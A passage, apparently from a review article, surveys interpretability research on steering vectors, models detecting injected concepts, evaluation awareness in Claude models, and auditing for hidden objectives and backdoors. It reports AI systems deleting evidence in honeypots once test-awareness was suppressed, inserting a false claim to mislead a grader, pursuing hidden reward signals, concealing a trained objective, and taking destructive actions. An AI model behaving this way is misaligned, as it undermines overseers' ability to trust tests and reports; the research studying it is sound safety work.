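Some features had the effects their labels suggested. Moving the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, while a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47 points. Raising a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%.

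Other features had effects that were hard to predict from their labels. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender-bias score by 10%, though one might have hoped it would lower the score. It also increased the age-bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the feature about immigration.

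Anthropic suggests that a feature's label may not predict the effect of steering because people label a feature by the text that activates it, but the effect depends on what later layers do with it. For example, turning up a feature that is active on discussions of sexism might make the model write more about sex differences, which a test could score as more biased.

Steering may have created the link between abortion and immigration. The range of steering strengths is some evidence against this, but a model can keep answering general-knowledge questions while its internal state is unusual in other ways. The researchers concede that adding a constant to the activations may produce states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. They also changed the activations on both the question and the answer, so the model may have processed the question differently.

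A small comparison with prompting provides better evidence. When the researchers used written instructions to change the model's answers on abortion and immigration, the unintended effects were comparable to those of steering. This suggests that the model already associated the two topics, probably because many people who write about them do. The experiment was preliminary and didn't cover the link between gender and age. Steering in random directions would be a useful comparison for that link, particularly because the researchers estimated each answer from only ten samples and the scores were noisy.

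Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering works on average, but that the size of the effect varies between inputs and that steering is unreliable for many behaviours. One striking reply from a steered model is therefore poor evidence of how the same steering will affect its replies to other inputs.

### Searching for a behaviour nobody has named

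A researcher who picks a feature by its label already has some idea of what to expect. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to find directions without a label, a list of examples or a guess about the behaviour. Their method looks for a direction that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, it maximises

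sum over tokens of (size of the change at the later layer)ᵖ

while keeping the length of the direction fixed at a value R. Without that limit, the program could always do better by pushing harder. The power p determines whether the program prefers many small changes or a few large ones. If p is 1, a change of 4 at one token counts the same as a change of 2 at each of two tokens. If p is 2, the single large change counts for 16 and the two small ones for only 8 in total.

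The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it until no small change improves it, so different starting points can lead to different directions. A person then has the model write with each direction added and reads the results. The search doesn't use the model's text, so nobody chooses in advance which behaviours will appear.

The idea behind the method is that the later layers of a network tend to absorb small disturbances, so if a short push has a large effect further on, those layers are probably using that direction for something. In most of the examples, at some intermediate length of push, the model wrote fluent text that differed from its usual reply. The method could easily have failed, with short pushes doing nothing and long ones producing gibberish.

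Random directions of the same length mostly left the usual reply unchanged or only reworded it. This suggests that the fluent new behaviour depends on the particular direction and not just on disturbing the model, but the evidence is an impression from many experiments rather than a count. In one run with a larger model, most of the 32 learned directions also only reworded its usual reply.

The researchers found the most useful direction in Qwen-1.8B, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions. They ran the search on a single arithmetic problem and found a direction that made the model write out its reasoning. Its accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%.

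This is fairly strong evidence that steering exposed an ability the model already had. The researchers added the same list of numbers for every problem, so the list couldn't have contained the answers. The arithmetic had to come from the model's own weights, and adding the list only made the model more likely to work through the steps. A simple check would be to ask the unaltered model to show its working, or to give it a few worked examples. If either also raised its accuracy, then ordinary testing could reveal the ability too.

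In another experiment, the team fine-tuned versions of Qwen-1.8B to contain a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. They then ran the search on one prompt without the trigger, and it found directions that brought out the hidden behaviour. A plain prompt containing the trigger would have produced the same behaviour, so the search revealed something the model could already do. But the task was simple, and the method failed to detect subtler backdoors.

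Even when a direction produces a real behaviour, it may not be the direction the model itself uses. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a 2024 follow-up, started with one direction from this method that made a model write code. It then generated more directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and more than 800 of them had similar effects. If the model used a single direction for writing code, directions at right angles to it should not have had this effect.

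*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such results that behavioural tests alone cannot single out one direction as the right one. If steering makes a model write code, that is good evidence that the model can write code, but weak evidence about how it represents the decision to do so.

### Can a model report that someone has planted a concept?

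Steering usually changes what a model writes about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tests whether a model can also report that somebody is steering it. Lindsey added a direction for a known concept to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In other trials he added nothing.

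The wording of the prompt matters, because a model can't be expected to guess what a researcher is doing to its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a prompt similar to Lindsey's, in which the speaker tells the model that they study the internals of neural networks, can inject "thoughts", and will do so on half of the trials. The model must then say whether a thought was injected and, if so, which concept it was about.

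At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept on only about 20% of trials, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, a critical re-examination. Models seem to rarely report an injection when there was none, which makes the 20% figure more meaningful. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts.

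Naming the concept is weaker evidence that a model noticed the injection than reporting an injected thought. A direction for oceans makes a model more likely to write "oceans" whether or not it has noticed anything, just as the bridge feature made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge. But the concept of oceans should not make a model report an injected thought. The timing of the report also helps to rule out the possibility that the model inferred from its own text that something was wrong. It could do that after writing several sentences about the sea, but not if it reports the injection at once, before mentioning the concept.

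A steered model might also give the right answer just because steering makes it more inclined to say "yes". Researchers can check for this by asking steered models unrelated questions to which the answer is no, or by changing the task. A general preference for "yes" can't explain a 2025 result by Godet, cited by Macar and colleagues, in which a model detected injections more often than chance on a task that didn't involve answering yes or no.

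*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment extensively on large open models. It found that models can often tell that something unusual has happened without being able to say what. The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. When they guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple, which would be odd if they could read the injected concept directly.

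Lederman and Mahowald investigated one possible mechanism, a mismatch between the steering and the prompt. A model steered towards oceans may in effect be predicting text about the sea, so the actual prompt, which is about an interpretability experiment, looks improbable. The model could use this as a sign that something is wrong. It would then be detecting a disturbance, which is a more limited ability than knowing its own thoughts.

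Training strongly affects how well models detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models answered as an assistant, a role they learn after their initial training on text, and concluded that this later training largely brings out the ability. Researchers can also train for it directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned to report injected concepts, including ones that hadn't appeared in its training. In one trial it correctly reported a thought about a volcano.

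The objection that steering may create a behaviour rather than expose it applies differently here, because the model is supposed to report the intervention itself. A plain prompt can't introduce a concept without words, so researchers can't test the same behaviour with natural inputs. The unaltered model never reports an injected thought, and it would be mistaken if it did. Steering might still expose an underlying ability to register unusual activations. Models with no special training for the task detected injected concepts, which suggests that some such ability exists, but the experiment can't show whether they use it when nothing has been injected.

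Injecting random directions can help test whether models detect a specific concept or only that something is abnormal. If they detect only an abnormality, a random direction that disturbs them enough should also lead them to report a thought and invent a concept for it. A random direction should have much less effect if detection depends on the concept. Results from varying the injection strength are harder to interpret, because weak injections may leave nothing to detect, while strong ones can make a model write about the concept without noticing the injection.

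### Models that return to the question while steering continues

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, ordinary questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering it towards something irrelevant. They didn't ask it to look for an intervention. In one example, they turned up a feature for human body positions. The model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started a much better explanation. The steering was still on, and the new explanation included a stray reference to a law of optics.

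The researchers used 38 questions and many unrelated features. They adjusted each feature's strength so that another language model, acting as judge, gave the model's first attempt at an answer about 30 out of 100. The judge counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started again, not if it quietly returned to the topic.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 replies. In about half of those, the last attempt was better than the first, giving a successful recovery rate of 3.8%. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families recovered less than 1% of the time. The researchers can't say whether size, design or training explains the difference. Without steering, models never restarted an answer in 7,892 replies.

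This last result doesn't show that steering created the behaviour, because a model that never goes off topic has no reason to start again. The researchers needed to find out how the unaltered model would respond to the same off-topic text.

The researchers took replies that had gone off topic under steering, placed their openings at the start of the unsteered model's replies, and let the model continue. The last row of the table gives the steered model's results on the same questions.

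| What the model received | Replies | Started again | Corrections that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 characters, no steering | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| First 1,100 characters, no steering | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| First 1,500 characters, no steering | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| First 2,000 characters, no steering | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, no added text | not given | 2–3% | about 50% |

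The unaltered model corrected itself more often and more successfully than the steered one. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They needed long off-topic replies, so they left out cases where the steered model had corrected itself early. Even so, the unsteered rates are about as high as the 7.4% in the main experiment, or higher. Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model start again. By supplying an unusual kind of text, steering exposed a behaviour the model already had. The same design could test whether Claude 3 Sonnet's self-reproach was a response to the abusive text.

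This means an internal alarm isn't needed to explain why the model stops, but it doesn't fully explain how the model then stays on topic while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 cases of recovery and compared three continuations under steering. The average relevance score was 8.7 with no added text and 30.4 after an equally long passage of good on-topic text from the unsteered model. The model's own text after it had corrected itself scored 54.5.

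The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half might come from an internal process that resists the steering, or a sentence such as "that's not right" may be a more effective reminder than ordinary text. The comparison also favours the model's own text, because the team selected those cases for having ended in a recovery, while the steered continuations after a borrowed passage included any failures.

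The way corrections varied with steering strength fits the account based on text. They were most common slightly below the strength the researchers had chosen for the main experiment. Weak steering left the model little to correct, and strong steering made it repeat itself. But the peak rate was only 2.7%, or roughly six of about 226 replies, so the exact relationship between strength and correction rate is uncertain.

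To test whether the effect depended on the autoencoder, the team made new directions from the titles of random Wikipedia articles. The model recovered in 3.6% of 278 replies, almost the same rate as before. This shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on one set of features, but it doesn't test the effect of meaningless noise, because the new directions still stood for particular topics.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that help the model recover. They compared the model's answers to the 38 questions with the same answers shuffled to follow the wrong questions, and found 26 features that seemed to distinguish matching answers from mismatched ones. Ablating all 26 during steering reduced the rate of starting again from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features that were active about as often and as strongly gave a recovery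 rate of 4.2%, so the drop probably wasn't just due to removing active features.

The role of the 26 features is less clear. The team first called them off-topic detectors, but dropped the name because only about half were clearly more active on off-topic text. One is labelled "Hesitation and uncertainty markers", and others seem to relate to formatting or the end of a statement. Removing only the features that were more active in on-topic text also reduced recovery, which the researchers hadn't predicted. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that difference is about three replies out of roughly 240, too few to confirm the result.

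A plain instruction had a much larger effect than removing features. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it started again in 31.7% of replies and recovered in 14.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction made it start again more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to improve the answer.

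The same behaviour could interfere with steering that developers use for safety, because the model can't distinguish harmful interventions from useful ones. For example, researchers who suppress a model's internal signs of being tested need to know whether the model is resisting the change. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test this kind of steering.

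## Do internal audits find behaviour that ordinary tests miss?

Developers test how a model behaves before they release it. These tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested, because it may act differently in real use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. This is easy to spot when the model writes that a scenario looks like a test, but a model could also represent it in its activations without writing it down, and anyone who read only its replies would miss it.

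### How did training change Claude Sonnet 4.5?

Ordinary tests had already shown that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. In more than 80% of them, the model wrote that it was being tested. It never took a misaligned action, meaning one that goes against its developers' intentions.

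The researchers then compared the final model with an earlier snapshot from post-training, the stage in which a model learns to act as an assistant. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot and checked that it worked on others. Then they ran both versions on the same texts and ranked the features by

change = average activity in the final model − average activity in the earlier snapshot

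This method doesn't require a hypothesis about what training has changed. On tests of misaligned behaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten with the largest increases. In the honeypots, a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" increased the most. The researchers measured it on the prompts alone, so the increase couldn't have come from the model's remarks about tests. The same top ten also included features for JavaScript code and for the ends of polite requests, so people still had to decide which changes were worth following up.

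The comparison also showed differences unrelated to testing. On questions that invite flattery, features for factual explanations became more active, which is consistent with behavioural tests in which the model flattered users less. On questions about the model's opinions, the feature that decreased most represents an AI reflecting on itself. Anthropic suggested that training may have made the model less inclined to give reflective answers about itself. Asking both snapshots the same questions could test this.

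A second comparison used only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models:

amplified score = final model's score + α × (final model's score − earlier model's score)

Setting α to 1 doubles the difference. The amplified model more often wrote that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its reply. It was also blunter with users who got facts wrong. Comparing outputs therefore gave evidence of the same awareness of being tested as the features did, and of a bluntness that Anthropic doesn't report finding from the features.

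### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the signs of a test?

The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent being in a test. Ten were features, including four from the comparison of snapshots. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that an AI is being tested in a simulated conversation and another stating that it is talking to a user. They steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token. The table compares the results with those of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

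| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with steering | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, but only some directions led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1–5% of cases. Steering with ten random features at the same strength led to no misaligned actions, so the effect probably didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

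In one honeypot, the model had been sharing a company's confidential techniques with students and had a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The unaltered model refused to delete it and didn't mention a test. After the researchers suppressed one of the directions, the model deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the original refusal. But the altered model didn't discuss whether it should delete the files, so the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

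The researchers induced these behaviours by steering the model, and they adjusted the steering strength to get large effects without garbling the text. They couldn't rule out that some directions represented ethical conduct as well as testing. To see whether the features matter in normal operation, they examined 1,000 replies that the earlier snapshot, which sometimes misbehaved, gave without steering. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly.

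Evaluation awareness therefore seems to account for some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in the honeypots, but probably not most of it. Even with steering, the final model did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. A test with natural inputs would need scenarios realistic enough not to activate these features, and Anthropic concluded that developers need more realistic tests.

The problem also affected what Anthropic published about its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to its system card, as quoted on Willison's blog, the company left out full results for extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often written that these scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected it to be aware of this even when it didn't write it down. Anthropic based this expectation on how similar the scenarios were, not on a measurement of the model's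 activations.

### Turning activations into sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduce a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. They train two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If it succeeds, the text must have carried much of the activation's information.

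Neither copy can do its job at first. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of many passages, describing what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. The two copies practised on these summaries. The team then trained them together with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training reinforces the ones that score well. The verbaliser wrote descriptions of each activation and scored higher the closer the reconstructor came to the original. The team measured the quality of the reconstruction by

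share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the share explained is 0.7. This share typically rose from 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries to 0.6–0.8 by the end of all training.

This procedure does not reward the verbaliser for writing true claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it wrongly claimed that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Such errors were common and did not become rarer during training. Claims about the general theme of a passage were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared once. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could compare with the passage. They had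 no similar way to check claims about what the model believed.

The verbaliser is also a language model, so it can make guesses that go beyond what the activation contains. Intervention tests give some reassurance. The team tested the carrot couplet again, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the line break, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the descriptions, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and in one case the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

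### How often did the descriptions mention a test the model hadn't?

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

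To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activations at each one. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test. For example, "this is a safety evaluation context" counted, while a remark about the format of an Indian chemistry exam did not. Two of the researchers also judged 186 of the descriptions and agreed with the judging model on 97% of them.

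The researchers counted a response as test-aware if even one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. This makes the measure sensitive to mistakes. If each description had a chance p of a false alarm, independent of the others, then

chance of wrongly flagging a response = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

When p is 0.1%, this is about 5%. Measuring responses from real use was therefore important too. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing tests.

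The team applied the method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities such as programming. The method flagged more than 5% of responses in ten of them, and in seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was in a test. Only in the blackmail scenario did the model write this in more than 5% of responses. There, the method flagged fewer responses than reading the text did, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the short passage where the model mentioned a test. Even right next to such a passage, the descriptions didn't mention a test.

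Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers checked these figures indirectly, by testing whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose in all six evaluations when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they steered it away. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

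The steering result shows that the verbaliser can detect a representation of testing when researchers add one. The rewritten prompts are better evidence about normal operation because nobody altered the model's activations, but they don't show what the representation does. A model may represent a question as exam-like without representing that anyone will grade its conduct, and this experiment measured the descriptions, not whether the model acted differently. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, and warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

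Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might also work. They prefer descriptions of activations because a model answering a follow-up question can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation and might lie. These reasons are sensible, but only a direct comparison would show how much the activations add.

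### Odd behaviour that auditors traced inside newer models

By 2026, Anthropic was using several interpretability methods to assess Claude Opus 4.6. In the best-documented cases, researchers looked inside the model to explain odd behaviour that had already appeared.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. Descriptions of the activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This suggests that the word didn't cause the switch. In four more conversations, each with a different language, the model represented the language of its reply well before writing in it.

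Because these representations often came before any plausible clue, the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the data. Internal evidence therefore led the researchers to a correct prediction about the training data, but ordinary use of the model had already revealed the behaviour.

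In another case, automated behavioural tests found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's result. The researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the reply more strongly than the tool's result did.

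The case from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, more closely resembles hidden intent. During training, the model was told to write a program without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a line claiming that it hadn't. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, reports that the tool revealed the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The full paper describes the added line as an apparent attempt to mislead whatever graded the task. A careful reader of the program could have seen the false claim, but would have had to guess its purpose.

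Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a toy example to test whether a model can respond to a reward without mentioning it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the model's activations and steered along the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. The behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur in the public version of the model.

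The system card for Claude Mythos 5 makes a similar claim. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic reports that the model's activations indicated it was aware that the actions were transgressive. The actions were visible without looking inside the model.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Nobody knew the right answer beforehand in any of these audits. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which the organisers knew the answer, because they had given a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim. They asked four teams who didn't know the aim to investigate the model.

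The aim was to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that rates responses during training to imitate human judgement. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the remaining five, which showed that it was pursuing high scores and hadn't just learned 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal why it behaved this way.

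The four teams investigated the model with different levels of access, and three also had a sample of its training data. After the teams' initial investigation, the organisers showed them one of the odd behaviours and asked them to find its cause and any other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

The decisive clue was the small part of the training data that described the reward model's errors. Once a team found it, they could read the full list of errors or ask the model for it. The teams found this data in different ways, including by testing the model's behaviour. One method was to start the model's reply with a made-up private note about what it should remember not to mention. The model sometimes continued the note by writing that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

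The fastest method used the model's internals. In 90 minutes, one researcher found the relevant data by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the active features of a sparse autoencoder, one of which was also active on the documents about reward models. At first, Anthropic thought this had extracted knowledge the model was hiding, but an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so connecting them didn't require looking inside the model.

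The features were more useful when auditors started from an odd reply. Searching the data for text similar to an omelette recipe that includes chocolate only finds more recipes. But while the model wrote such a recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking. Turning these features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and real training data may not contain one small set of documents that explains everything.

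### Could newer tools manage without the training data?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied its tools. They wanted to see whether natural language autoencoders could reveal the objective when nobody could search the data. They trained these and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents.

The auditor could sometimes identify the cause with only a natural language autoencoder and the ability to talk to the model. Typically, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then had the verbaliser describe the activations and found references to known errors in reward models. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits but not for the idea that linked them. When the auditor could search the general training text that contained the invented documents,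 plain search worked well and the natural language autoencoder added no benefit.

The researchers made some choices that favoured the new tool. They placed it at the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors, and the output from versions at a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the scoring instructions to give more credit to evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old instructions undervalued. They calibrated the new instructions against 22 reports that two of them had scored by hand, then left the instructions unchanged for all the runs.

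The tool helped the auditor identify the common cause of the odd behaviours, but it did not significantly increase how many of them the auditor found. In this exercise, at least, looking inside the model mainly helped explain behaviour already found through conversation.

### Are the gains just better prompting?

An auditor with access to a model's internals might also ask it better questions. The internal tool could then be credited with a finding that a plain conversation would have revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the questions.

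Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. Each case had ten facts, but a rule used only one to four of them. For example, a model might answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and a third to give no explanation.

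A predictor made of two other language models received ten cases with the hidden-rule model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool. It inferred a rule and used it to predict the model's answers to 90 more cases. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models per column.

| Extra information for the predictor | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
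|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graphs | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No language model, vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When a model's explanations of its own behaviour were true, prompting it to complete a sentence that began "yes, because" or "no, because" worked best. When its explanations weren't true, gradients and relevance patching helped. A gradient measures how quickly the model's preference for yes over no changes as the numbers representing each fact change. Relevance patching is a related way to score each fact's influence. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit.

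The gains were small, as the last row shows. On models with false explanations, a simple program that never looked inside the model did nearly as well as the best internal method. The program had a considerable advantage because it assumed, correctly, that the rule was a decision tree, and an auditor usually wouldn't know that. The internal methods helped more when examples were scarce. With only three answered cases, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten percentage points on models without truthful explanations.

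Zhong and colleagues also give a limit on what any internal tool can contribute:

largest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the case already provide. If I is 0.02 nats, the gain can't exceed 0.1, or ten percentage points. If I is zero, the tool can't help, even if it reveals a lot about the model.

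The researchers' analysis of the scores that each tool gave to the facts in a case helps to explain why some tools failed. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but about 2% at most in scores from the sparse autoencoder methods. Those methods could show that the model represented a car's colour, for example, but not whether colour affected its decision.

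Pando is a narrow test that uses a small model and artificial rules. The team also used existing sparse autoencoders and transcoders without retraining them on the fine-tuned models, so these tools may have lacked features for the new rules. The results are still a reason for caution about audits that report gains from internal tools without giving an auditor who lacks those tools the same chance to question the model.

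### How much can auditors learn from outputs alone?

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for natural behaviour, whereas Zhong and colleagues planted the behaviour they studied. Their program, CHIVE, works without access to a model's activations. It takes prompts from real conversations and collects 30 replies to each. A language model reads the replies, picks out something unexpected and forms hypotheses about the cause. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Another model checks whether the results support the explanation.

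In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = (random whole number from 0 to max − 1) + min

In 26 of 30 replies, the model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30 replies. The original names had apparently caused the mistake by suggesting that the function does something different.

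Other findings were more relevant to safety. In one, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and CHIVE traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Each investigation cost roughly one or two dollars. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since run CHIVE on Qwen3.6-27B to produce training data.

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test tools that examine a model's internals. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the behaviour's frequency had moved by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had moved by 15 or less. In some trials, Opus could also consult a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions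 about activations.

None of the three tools improved the predictors' predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after the team put considerable effort into improving how the predictors used the tools. The tools sometimes helped. On the randomNum question, the natural language autoencoder produced text about a number "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases, the tools misled the predictor or missed the relevant fact. Their outputs usually described both the part of the prompt under discussion and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases.

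The test excluded methods such as steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene might effectively run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The test therefore isn't evidence against the intervention tests that support many findings from attribution graphs. It also involved explaining behaviour that output-based screening had already found, so it can't show whether examining a model's internals would reveal something the screening had missed.

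CHIVE can certainly miss things. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of replies to a prompt, the chance that it appears at all among 30 replies is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

and even then the screening model has to notice it. A behaviour that needs an unusual trigger won't appear unless one of the prompts happens to contain it. This is where internal evidence could in principle help most, as it did with the strings that GPT models could not repeat.

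### What if nobody can check the answer?

The CHIVE paper questions the practical value of natural language autoencoders, although three of the four people who wrote it also worked on these tools. Karvonen and colleagues partly defend the tools by pointing out that their test had to use behaviour whose cause anyone could establish by changing the prompt. Auditors usually turn to internals when no such check is available, for instance to find out whether a model knew it was concealing something. Behaviour like this is also more complicated than a coding mistake, so the model may represent it more clearly.

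This is a reasonable argument for continuing to use the tools, but it isn't evidence that they work in those cases. Nobody can tell how often a tool is wrong without a way to check its answers. Karvonen and colleagues find it discouraging that the tools failed on simple behaviour whose causes people could check.

Karvonen and colleagues also think that claims about what a model believed often depend on an unstated prediction. If an auditor concludes that a model bypassed a permission because it regarded this as legitimate, the conclusion is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it known the bypass wasn't legitimate. An auditor can test this by changing the prompt to clearly forbid the bypass. They recommend treating claims about causes as suggestive evidence until such tests exist. They also suggest that system cards distinguish what only the internal tool revealed from what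 a reader could learn from the conversation, because most of the published case studies don't make that comparison.

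## Is a finding better evidence because it came before the behaviour?

Karvonen and colleagues want auditors to turn claims about a model's internals into predictions they could refute by changing the prompt. Philosophers have long disagreed about how strongly a successful prediction supports a theory. They contrast prediction with accommodation, which means building a theory to fit facts already known. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it.

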